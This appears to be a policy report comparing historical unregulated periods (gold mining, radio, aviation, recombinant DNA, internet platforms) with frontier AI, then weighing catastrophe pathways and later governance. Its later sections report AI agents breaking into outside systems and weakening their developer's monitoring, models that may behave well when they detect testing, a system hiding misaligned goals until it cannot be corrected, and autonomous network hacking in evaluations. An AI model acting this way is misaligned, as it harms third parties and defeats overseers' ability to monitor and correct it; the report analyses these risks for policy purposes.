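The peace among Americans did not extend to everyone else. Anderson and Hill say they consider only the non-indigenous white population. Yet about half the miners at the first diggings in 1848 were Indigenous, according to Bunk, a history site, and they faced violence and enslavement. McDowell's *We the Miners* describes how the majority in the camps expelled foreign miners and let their countrymen massacre Native Americans. Government did not protect either group. In 1850 California's legislature imposed a tax of $20 a month on every foreign miner, and repealed it the next year largely because merchants were losing customers.

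Congress then wrote the miners' system into federal law. *An Act granting the Right of Way to Ditch and Canal Owners* (U.S. Congress, 1866) opened mineral land to citizens and to immigrants who had declared their intention to become citizens, subject to "the local customs or rules of miners". This left out Chinese miners, the second-largest foreign group, because American law didn't let them become citizens. *An Act to promote the Development of the mining Resources* (U.S. Congress, 1872) kept the clause on local customs, which was still in the U.S. Code (2020). The 1872 law remains in effect, according to *The U.S. Mining Industry and the Rosemont Decision* (Kaboli and Vann, 2024). *Hardrock Mining* (Flynn, 2005) points out that companies that take gold from federal land under this law pay no royalty, unlike companies that take oil or gas.

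Frontier AI developers resemble the miners, since California's SB 53 treats a company's safety framework much as the 1866 law treated a camp's code. But a miner could see when a neighbour's claim lay idle and could then take it over. An AI company can't easily see inside a rival's laboratory, and it doesn't get the rival's model if it catches the rival breaking its own framework.

The miners' rules also did little about harm to outsiders. From the 1850s, companies washed away hillsides with jets of water, and the debris buried farms downstream. No camp had a reason to stop this, and a federal court did so only in 1884. Most victims of an AI accident would, like the farmers, be outsiders to the industry that caused it.

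### Radio stations

American radio had a licensing system before it had an unregulated period. Under a 1912 law written for messages between ships and shore, the Commerce Department assigned each station a frequency and hours of operation. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that the department had no power to do this. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, could have appealed but gave up the department's control. Stations moved to frequencies they preferred and raised their power, and almost 200 new ones went on the air over the following months. On 23 February 1927 the Radio Act created a commission that could license stations if they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

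In the standard account, Congress had to act because broadcasters were ruining radio for everyone. Kirkpatrick's *Regulation Before Regulation* describes "a cacophonous tower of Babel" and a Congress that dithered until the courts forced it to respond. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1943, reasoning that only a limited number of stations can operate without interfering with one another, so the government has to choose among them.

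The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in 1959. Land is limited too, and nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same plot, but the government doesn't usually decide who gets each field. It defines what an owner may do and lets people buy and sell. Coase thought the government could do the same with frequencies, starting with an auction. Hazlett (1987), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, adds that stopping interference requires clear rights to each frequency but doesn't require officials to pick the broadcasters.

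Unlike Coase, Hazlett thinks Congress understood the economics perfectly well. In 1926, the Chicago Tribune's station complained that another station, Oak Leaves, had moved too close to its frequency. An Illinois court ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilocycles away because the Tribune had been using its frequency for longer. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) summarises Hazlett's argument that the court was creating property rights based on first use, much as the mining camps had, and that Congress passed the Radio Act partly to prevent this.

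Hazlett thinks the big stations and the politicians both gained from the Act. A summary of his case published by Clemson University (2017) describes the public-interest test as "money in the bank" for large commercial stations, because it could keep new competitors out. Politicians got influence over what stations broadcast. Hazlett suspects Hoover of letting the chaos spread to put pressure on Congress. He and the Hoover Institution both quote a line from Hoover's memoirs that one obstacle to legislation was "the very success of the voluntary system". The line shows that Hoover knew a crisis would help him, but it doesn't establish that he wanted one.

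Moss and Fein accept that Congress knew about property rights but offer a more flattering explanation of why it rejected them. Lawmakers feared that one company could buy up the stations and control what Americans heard about politics. A new competitor couldn't break a radio monopoly as it might a newspaper monopoly, because there would be no frequency left for it. The Act also barred foreigners from controlling stations, which is hard to explain as a favour to station owners, since it reduced the number of potential buyers.

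Both motives could have played a part, and we can't tell from a single state court order how well property rights would have worked across the country. The two sides agree about who wanted a law, which matters more for understanding how unregulated periods end. Large stations had invested in equipment and audiences, and interference threatened both. Listeners could hear the problem every evening. Congress had put off the subject for years, but it acted within ten months of the court ruling.

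Commercial broadcasting did well under regulation. In 1928 the new commission gave most of the best frequencies to large commercial stations, and many small educational stations later closed. Licences also stayed free for decades. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) reports that the government first auctioned some in July 1994, for paging services, and had collected $52.6 billion from auctions by the end of 2008.

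The federal government's control over AI releases as of June 2026 resembles radio licensing before April 1926. In both cases, the Commerce Department relied on a law that Congress had written for another purpose, and most companies went along with it. A court could end the arrangement for AI as suddenly as one did for radio, but Congress would probably feel much less pressure to replace it. Radio stations suffered as soon as licensing collapsed, whereas AI developers would be freer to release their models, and most of their customers would notice nothing wrong.

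### Aircraft companies

The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and Connecticut passed the first state law on aviation in 1911, but in the early 1920s no federal law required civilian pilots to have a licence or their aircraft to pass inspection. After the First World War, travelling pilots known as barnstormers bought surplus military planes cheaply and went from town to town performing stunts and selling rides. Newspapers reported their crashes, and readers didn't carefully distinguish barnstormers from companies that wanted to carry mail or passengers.

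This was expensive for the companies. Banks hesitated to lend to them, insurers charged them heavily, and most people were afraid to fly. Aircraft makers and operators lobbied through their trade association, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, for federal licences and inspections. They also preferred one federal system to 48 state ones, since a plane could cross several states in a day.

Congress still took years to agree, partly because members disputed how much power the federal government had over flights within a single state. In September 1925 the Navy airship Shenandoah broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 men. An Army officer, Billy Mitchell, publicly accused the military's leaders of criminal negligence, and President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation. The board recommended civil regulation, and Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The law did follow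 an accident, but the Act wouldn't have regulated a military airship, and the industry had been asking for a law for several years.

The Act required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and write traffic rules. It also required the department to run beacons and other navigation aids, so the companies got a valuable public service along with their new duties. The department took over the Post Office's lighted airway for mail planes, begun in 1923, which became part of the national system. Licences and certificates are still the basis of American aviation law.

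Later accidents led to stricter regulation. In 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting and helped lead to a new law in 1938. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency. The industry had wanted enough regulation to make customers confident, but safe flying turned out to require more.

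Some AI companies are in a similar position to the aircraft makers. A hospital or bank may hesitate to let an AI agent into its systems after reading that another company's agent broke into someone else's systems. A government certificate could reassure it, and careful developers might gain more from that than they spent on testing. But engineers in 1926 could already judge fairly well whether a wing would hold. Nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a capable agent will behave well outside the laboratory, so a certificate might give customers more confidence in an agent than the evidence justifies.

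### Geneticists

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers had found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, and many laboratories would soon be able to do such work.

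In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the dangers. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

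Many of the scientists acted because they feared an accident. Lawyers at Asilomar also warned them that they could face ruinous lawsuits, and some hoped that if they regulated themselves, politicians would leave them alone. That largely happened, as Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none.

The guidelines were mandatory for laboratories that took NIH money but not for private companies, most of which followed them voluntarily. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for several months in 1976 and made the guidelines mandatory for everyone in the city in 1977. The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated that the work was safer than Berg and others had feared. The guidelines still exist, along with the local committees that review experiments.

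Asilomar is the best of these examples for people who hope that AI developers will restrain themselves, because the scientists stopped before anyone had been hurt. It's also an easy case, since the pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and there was little money to be made from them yet. Competition soon strained the rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified for such work.

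AI developers had a similar opportunity in March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company announced a pause. The American geneticists mostly depended on one public agency that could cut off their grants, whereas AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who may leave if a company slows down.

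The geneticists' fears also proved exaggerated, as far as anyone can tell, and nobody knows whether their precautions prevented an accident. The scientists gave up very little and loosened the rules once they had better evidence, although a sceptic could take the episode as evidence that experts overestimate the dangers of new technology. If AI developers paused for a few months and then found that their fears were unjustified, they could resume too, but they would give up far more than the geneticists did.

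### Internet platforms

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message a user had posted. The court reasoned that Prodigy was acting as a publisher because it removed some offensive messages. Four years earlier another court had decided in favour of CompuServe, which didn't review what its users posted. Together the rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate at all.

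Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to remove that incentive, and it became law in February 1996. Under it, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts there, and the service may remove material in good faith without losing this protection. In 1997 a federal appeals court read the law very broadly. A man had sued America Online for being slow to remove false messages that connected him with the Oklahoma City bombing. The court held that Section 230 protected the company even though he had told it about the messages.

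Congress had meant to regulate the internet. Section 230 was part of a law that also made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down most of those restrictions in 1997, so internet companies kept Section 230's protection without the main duties that had come with it.

Many people have wanted to change Section 230 since then, but for incompatible reasons. Republicans often complain that platforms remove too much, and Democrats that they remove too little. The companies, which grew enormously under the law, have lobbied to keep it. They have a good argument that a small site that lets the public post reviews might close if any review could bring a lawsuit. Congress made an exception for sex trafficking in 2018 and passed the Take It Down Act, on nonconsensual intimate images, in 2025, but it has passed no general law on how platforms should handle harmful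 material. The European Union passed one in 2022 and Britain in 2023.

Section 230 is a binding law, but it reduces what companies have to do. For many online harms, Congress took away the lawsuits that supporters of light regulation usually rely on. Cox and Wyden have said that the law doesn't protect a company from liability for what its own chatbot writes. If they are right, AI developers are more exposed to lawsuits than platforms were. A new federal law that shielded developers while imposing few duties could put them in the platforms' position, and the history of Section 230 suggests that such a law would be hard to repeal.

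### Conditions rather than a rule

The Brookings Institution's *History's message about regulating AI* argues that innovators generally make the rules while a technology is new, but only until those rules begin to infringe on the public interest, when government oversight becomes important. Neither the miners nor the platforms fit this pattern well. Congress adopted the miners' rules and kept many of them, and the platforms have kept their immunity despite years of public anger. Radio stations didn't fit either, since many of them wanted the government to step in sooner than it did.

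| Case | Number of actors | Visibility of harm | Did the industry gain from rules? | Foreign competition | Time to a binding rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold miners | Tens of thousands | High inside the camps, but miners ignored much of the harm to outsiders | Yes, fewer fights over claims | Little, since the gold was in California | About 2 years to camp codes, 18 to a federal law |
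| Radio | About 700 stations by 1927 | High, listeners heard it every evening | Yes, especially large stations | Little | About 6 years from the first regular broadcasts, 10 months from the collapse of licensing |
| Civil aviation | Many pilots, few large companies | High, crashes made the news | Yes, through public confidence and navigation aids | Some, European airlines were ahead | 22 years from the first flight, about 7 from the end of the war |
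| Recombinant DNA | A few hundred scientists | None, the danger was hypothetical | Partly, by avoiding stricter laws | Some, but Britain adopted similar rules | About 3 years, for NIH-funded work |
| Internet platforms | Thousands, then a few giants | Mixed, with scattered victims | Mostly no | Little at first | No general American law after 30 years |
| Frontier AI in the United States | A handful of leading developers | Mixed, and the worst harms are hypothetical | Divided | Strong | About 3 years from ChatGPT to the first state law, no federal law by December 2026 |

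The number of actors explains little about why some unregulated periods ended without a disaster, since tens of thousands of miners and a few hundred geneticists both wrote rules. The visibility of the harm doesn't explain much either. The geneticists acted on a danger nobody had seen, while platforms still faced no general law after their harms were widely reported.

Who suffered from the lack of rules is a better guide to whether an unregulated period ends without a disaster. Miners lost time to quarrels, radio stations lost listeners, and aircraft companies lost customers, so each group had a selfish reason to want order. The geneticists faced lawsuits and the threat of harsher legislation. The platforms, by contrast, profited from the absence of rules while other people bore most of the harm. This explanation fits all five American cases, but five are far too few to prove it.

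If this pattern holds for AI, developers will accept some rules long before others. They have reason to want security standards for agents, because an agent that breaks into a customer's systems hurts the whole industry, and one of the victims in 2026 was Hugging Face, an AI company. They have much less reason to want a law that lets officials block a profitable model or limit how developers use it internally. Such rules mainly protect outsiders, like the farmers below the mines, who needed a court to help them.

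None of the five industries faced a rivalry like the one between American and Chinese AI companies, so these cases can't show whether an industry will accept costly rules during an international race. Aviation comes closest, and foreign competition helped the case for regulating it. Supporters argued that American companies couldn't catch up with Europe's until passengers trusted them. That argument works for AI only if safer systems also sell better. Developers facing a rule that would delay a model by six months would more likely tell Congress that China was catching up.

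## What an unregulated period would do to the risk of catastrophe

An unregulated period could make a catastrophe more likely in four ways. Companies might test models less before releasing them, dangerous abilities might spread to many more users, people might lose control of an AI system, or governments might fight over who leads in AI.

People disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. In one large survey of experts, a loss of $100 billion was enough to qualify. Other researchers mean human extinction, or a disaster from which civilisation never recovers. An unregulated period could make a $100 billion loss quite likely but have little effect on the risk of extinction or permanent collapse.

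### What experts estimate

Barnett and Scher rate how much of each danger their four scenarios involve:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light-touch | High | High | Middling | Middling |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threats of sabotage | Middling | Low | High | Middling |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Middling |

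The ratings are the judgment of Barnett and Scher's team at MIRI, not measurements or the view of the whole institute. The team rates the risk of misuse as high in the light-touch scenario because it expects theft and open releases to put powerful models in many hands. It rates the risk of war as only moderate because private companies would alarm China less than a military project would. "Bad lock-in" means something like a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Several competing developers might spread power more evenly than one government project, but Barnett and Scher think the net effect is unclear.

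Loss of control gets the same rating whether the US government or private companies are in charge. On this view, the danger comes mainly from building very capable AI quickly, so a government that took over the companies and kept up their pace would not remove the danger.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something less tangible,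 such as democracy.

The experts did this once on the assumption that nobody added new precautions against AI risks, and once on the assumption that governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective ones. These are their average estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030:

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
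| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely. Experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the two risks at the top of the table. They also thought practical precautions would more than halve the chance of it leading to a catastrophe.

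These percentages are probably too high. Experts gave all 24 risks, including AI that works less well for some groups of people than for others, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. The experts divided 100 points among five boxes, and they may have been reluctant to leave one almost empty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose specialists in AI risk, who had no track record as forecasters and may worry more than other experts do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a far deadlier disaster.

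The gap between the two columns doesn't measure what a law would achieve either. Companies could take many practical precautions voluntarily, and the experts may have imagined quite different ones. The survey is better evidence that specialists regard racing as a serious danger than of how large that danger is.

### Less testing before release

A company can't guard against a dangerous ability that it hasn't found, and finding one takes time. The race models show why a company might spend less time looking. Barnett and Scher also worry about "sandbagging", in which a developer makes little effort to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, gives outside testers a weaker version or leaves the worst results out of its report. Without a binding rule on testing, sandbagging might be legal.

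Companies also say little in public about this danger. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Almost none of the companies acknowledged competitive dynamics or dangerous capabilities as a risk. This is weak evidence about testing, because a company can manage a risk without mentioning it, and the sample excludes several leading AI developers because they aren't publicly traded.

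Neither study shows that a company skipped a particular test to beat a rival, and companies have sometimes shown restraint, such as when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. The best reason to doubt this pathway is that testing before release may not prevent much. It comes too late for a model that has already caused trouble inside the company, and it may miss a model that behaves well because it can tell it is being tested. If current tests catch few of the worst dangers, neither cutting them short nor requiring more of them by law would change the risk much.

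### Dangerous abilities in many hands

When a powerful model is expensive to run, few people can misuse it on a large scale. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an AI model that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did about as well for 0.04 cents, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). The price of AI has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

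If a criminal project needs $1 million of AI use today and that cost falls at Epoch AI's rate, the project would need about $77,000 in a year, $5,900 in two years and $460 in three. If a government waited three years to regulate because only rich organisations could afford the project, almost anyone would be able to afford it by then.

The rate varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. At the lowest rate, 3.23-fold, the same project would still cost about $30,000 after three years. All these figures come from benchmarks such as mathematics and science questions, so they may not apply to hacking or biology.

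Open-weight models also spread abilities, because users can run them at home without the developer's permission. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Developers can monitor customers of their own services and close the accounts of those who misuse them, but they can't do either to someone using a downloaded copy.

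Tabarrok thinks open models are less of a threat than they look, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. He seems to have business competition in mind, but the point also applies to security when attacker and defender are competing at the same task. For example, a bank that uses the best model to find its own software flaws may stay ahead of a thief with last year's model. If an old model is already good enough to guide an amateur through making a biological virus, though, a better model elsewhere doesn't take that ability away.

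### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The recent rise in AI-assisted hacking is a partial test of these arguments about misuse. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws companies were discovering. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

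Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that attackers take software that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences and connect it to a cheap open model, or to a commercial model through an illegal reseller. The resulting agents search a network exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. Both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools.

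American agencies have reported much the same. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice issued on 5 December, describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI and doesn't imply here that the attackers have superhuman systems.) Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the federal cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" such attacks, but the FBI named no victims or culprits.

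These reports support the claim that misuse spreads as capable models become cheap and open, but not the claim that it soon becomes catastrophic. The NCSC found that the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier.

However, organisations may not prevent the attacks that they could. Many have neglected basic security for years because few attackers had time to look for their mistakes, but an agent can now find a forgotten password in minutes. Requiring hospitals and power companies to fix such mistakes might therefore do more to stop today's attacks than a rule for AI developers.

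Stronger models may change this. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network used to test AI systems for the British government. The network had stronger defences than an earlier one, and the testers did not deliberately plant a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in without human help on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

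Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It cautions that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Even so, a week after its reassuring report, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which tells all organisations to rethink their risks.

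The autumn attackers mostly didn't need models this good. If open models stay about a year behind, criminals could have comparable models without safeguards by late 2027. If good security practice still stops nearly all attacks then, the case for expecting a cyber catastrophe will look much weaker.

### Loss of control

Developers train an AI system until it behaves as they want, but they can't reliably inspect the goals it has acquired. A system with the wrong goals might therefore hide them until people could no longer correct it. Barnett and Scher expect this to happen by default if developers build superintelligence soon, and they think it would probably kill everyone. Competition makes this outcome more likely because it pushes companies to let AI systems act with less supervision and leaves researchers less time to notice problems, so they solve only the easy ones.

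The best recent evidence that AI might pursue goals nobody intended is the series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems and weakened the company's own monitoring. Developers say less about this danger than about more familiar ones. In Saeri and colleagues' sample of company documents, only 15% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged it, compared with 85% for the risk of discrimination.

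The incidents show that training and supervision can fail, but they don't show that the agents wanted power or would have resisted being switched off. Breaking a rule to finish an assigned task is closer to overeagerness than to rebellion. Barnett and Scher refer readers to earlier work instead of arguing in detail for how likely a loss of control is, so their "high" rating will persuade mainly those who already accept that work.

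It is also unclear how much an ordinary AI law would help, since a rule on releases doesn't cover training or internal use. To reduce this danger, a law would have to slow development of the most capable systems until researchers understood them, or make developers prove that they could control such systems. Nobody yet knows how to prove that for a system more capable than its overseers.

### Conflict between states

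Katzke and Futerman warn that a government might attack a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. An unregulated period could make such an attack more likely if developers failed to protect their models from foreign spies. Barnett and Scher expect companies on the current course to build advanced systems before they can keep other states from stealing them. A theft would turn a comfortable lead into a close race, in which each government would have less time to check whether the other was about to move ahead.

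States already use AI against each other in ways short of war, as the state-sponsored use of Artex shows. But governments have hacked and spied on one another for decades without going to war over it. The countries most likely to fight over AI also have nuclear weapons, which give them strong reasons to avoid war.

Ending the unregulated period could make war more likely, depending on what replaces it. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war higher under a national project or mutual sabotage than under the light-touch scenario. Compulsory security against theft might help on balance, since it would protect a lead without signalling a plan to dominate anyone. However, it would also make it harder for a nervous rival to check what is being developed.

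### Why the date of the rules matters

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe is 1% every year. The chance of one within five years is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Now suppose that the annual chance starts at 0.5% and doubles every year as AI improves. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for all five years is 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92, or about 85.3%, which leaves a 14.7% chance of catastrophe.

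| Years without rules | Constant 1% a year | 0.5%, doubling every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 14.7% |

After three years, someone judging by experience so far might not be able to tell the two cases apart. Most of the danger in the second case comes in the last two years, so the date effective rules arrive matters more than the average risk before then.

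The same numbers can also support waiting until lawmakers know more. In the doubling case, a mediocre law that immediately halved the risk would cut the five-year total to 7.6%. A better law that arrived after three years and removed three quarters of the remaining risk would cut it to 6.3%, so it would be worth the wait. If the better law took four years to arrive, the total would be 9.2%, and the mediocre early law would be better. People who favor waiting therefore need some reason to think they will know when to stop.

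How fast the danger grows depends partly on how fast AI improves. The length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to research cited by Saeri and colleagues. In the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing to delay it. In 2025, Barnett and Scher thought AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. If the short forecasts are right, a law that takes as long as the first useful steamboat law did would come far too late.

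Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. If the invented risk doubled every five years instead of every year, it would add up to only 3.3% over the first five years. Delaying the better law from the end of the third year to the end of the fourth would add about half a percentage point of risk, compared with nearly three points in the fast case. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is today can still disagree about how urgently it needs rules if they expect the risk to grow at different rates.

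The risk might also fall over time if defences improved faster than dangerous abilities, or if researchers solved the problem of control. Neither column of the table would then be a good guide.

### Learning from small failures

Supporters of early deployment think it can make AI safer. Millions of users try things no test team would think of, and they find faults while AI systems are still too weak to do great damage. If developers instead kept their systems in the laboratory until they were very powerful, the first fault anyone found might do terrible damage.

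Software security gives this argument some support. The head of the NCSC said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Large companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Britain is also planning Cyber Shield, a national defence system that would use AI agents to find and reduce threats, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

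In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a broader version of this idea called defensive acceleration. People would invest heavily in technologies that protect against attack instead of trying to slow all of AI. If defence became good enough, the world could survive some dangerous people having powerful AI, and no government would need to control everyone's access to it.

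Barnett and Scher object that defenders would have to build this protection quickly and keep it ahead of every new weapon. They think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but the first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world had to wait longer. Even if an attacker releases a virus only once, defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and deliver it to billions of people.

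This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone, but defenders can also act before an outbreak by screening orders for synthetic DNA and cleaning the air in public buildings. Barnett and Scher accept that strict controls on the supplies needed for dangerous technologies would make the plan more plausible, but point out that these controls would probably require much more government involvement. Defensive acceleration could then reduce the need for rules on AI developers while adding rules for companies that sell DNA.

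Even in computer security, defence may fall behind for a while. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough to act alone. A few bad years would be tolerable if companies could restore their systems from backups afterwards, but deaths from a pandemic can't be reversed.

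### Whether people can see early failures and recover from them

The case for learning through deployment depends on early failures being visible and recoverable. Most hacking is recoverable, and victims usually discover it eventually. The deliberate release of a biological virus would be visible but perhaps not recoverable. The theft of a model or an AI system's intention to escape might stay hidden for years, and either could lead to irreversible harm. People can reasonably accept an unregulated period if they expect AI failures to be mostly like hacking, but expecting even a few of the other kinds is a good reason to want rules in advance.

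Researchers could study how easily people can detect faults in AI systems before a disaster happens. One team could secretly train a harmful goal into a model and ask another team to find it. If the second team nearly always succeeded, even as models became more capable, people would have much better grounds for expecting to notice real faults early. If it often failed, years of good behaviour from AI systems would be weak evidence of safety.

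In biology, researchers could compare how well amateurs carry out harmless laboratory work with and without help from the best open model. If the AI-assisted group did much better, that would suggest that dangerous models had already spread too widely to be recalled. Health agencies could test defences by timing how long they took to detect a simulated outbreak and produce a treatment. If that time fell from months to weeks, Barnett and Scher's objection would be much weaker.

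Real incidents could also help if someone records when each one began and when people first noticed it. If the delay between the two shortened as AI agents became more capable, that would support the case for learning by deploying. If investigators kept finding break-ins and disabled monitors that had gone unnoticed for months, the small number of known failures would be no reason for confidence.

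## What an unregulated period would do to later governance

If Congress passes its first law on frontier AI in 2030, AI companies will have had years to grow rich, customers will have organised their work around AI, and people everywhere will have copied open-weight models. This would make rules harder to pass or enforce. But lawmakers would also have four more years of evidence about what goes wrong, which could make the rules better.

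### Money and elections

AI companies can spend part of their income to influence the people who might regulate them. In the 2026 American elections, companies and their investors did this mainly through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future, the biggest network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

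Their spending achieved little. The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

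The networks may have expected this. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These results count against a simple version of the entrenchment argument, in which a rich industry buys the legislature it wants. But election results don't show how many politicians stayed quiet about AI to avoid becoming a target. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) thinks the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs get much of their leverage in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have weakened that leverage. Leading the Future copied their model, so its losses may weaken its leverage too.

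Lobbying is less visible and probably matters more. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million. Companies of this size could easily spend much more. People who vote against a data centre are also unlikely to follow details such as how a bill defines a "critical safety incident", and legislators in California and New York weakened their AI bills by changing details of that kind.

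Some AI companies favor more oversight, but if the industry keeps growing, those that oppose a rule in 2030 will have far more money to fight it than they have now. So far, the industry's money has grown much faster than its public support.

### Products that people come to depend on

People can dislike an industry and still rely on what it sells. On 20 November 2026, two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the report, says the investigation also examined whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

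The chairs think this has happened before. In the foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they recall another House committee's 2012 warning that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American phone networks. Many small and rural carriers kept installing it anyway because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Police departments and power companies likewise came to rely on cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

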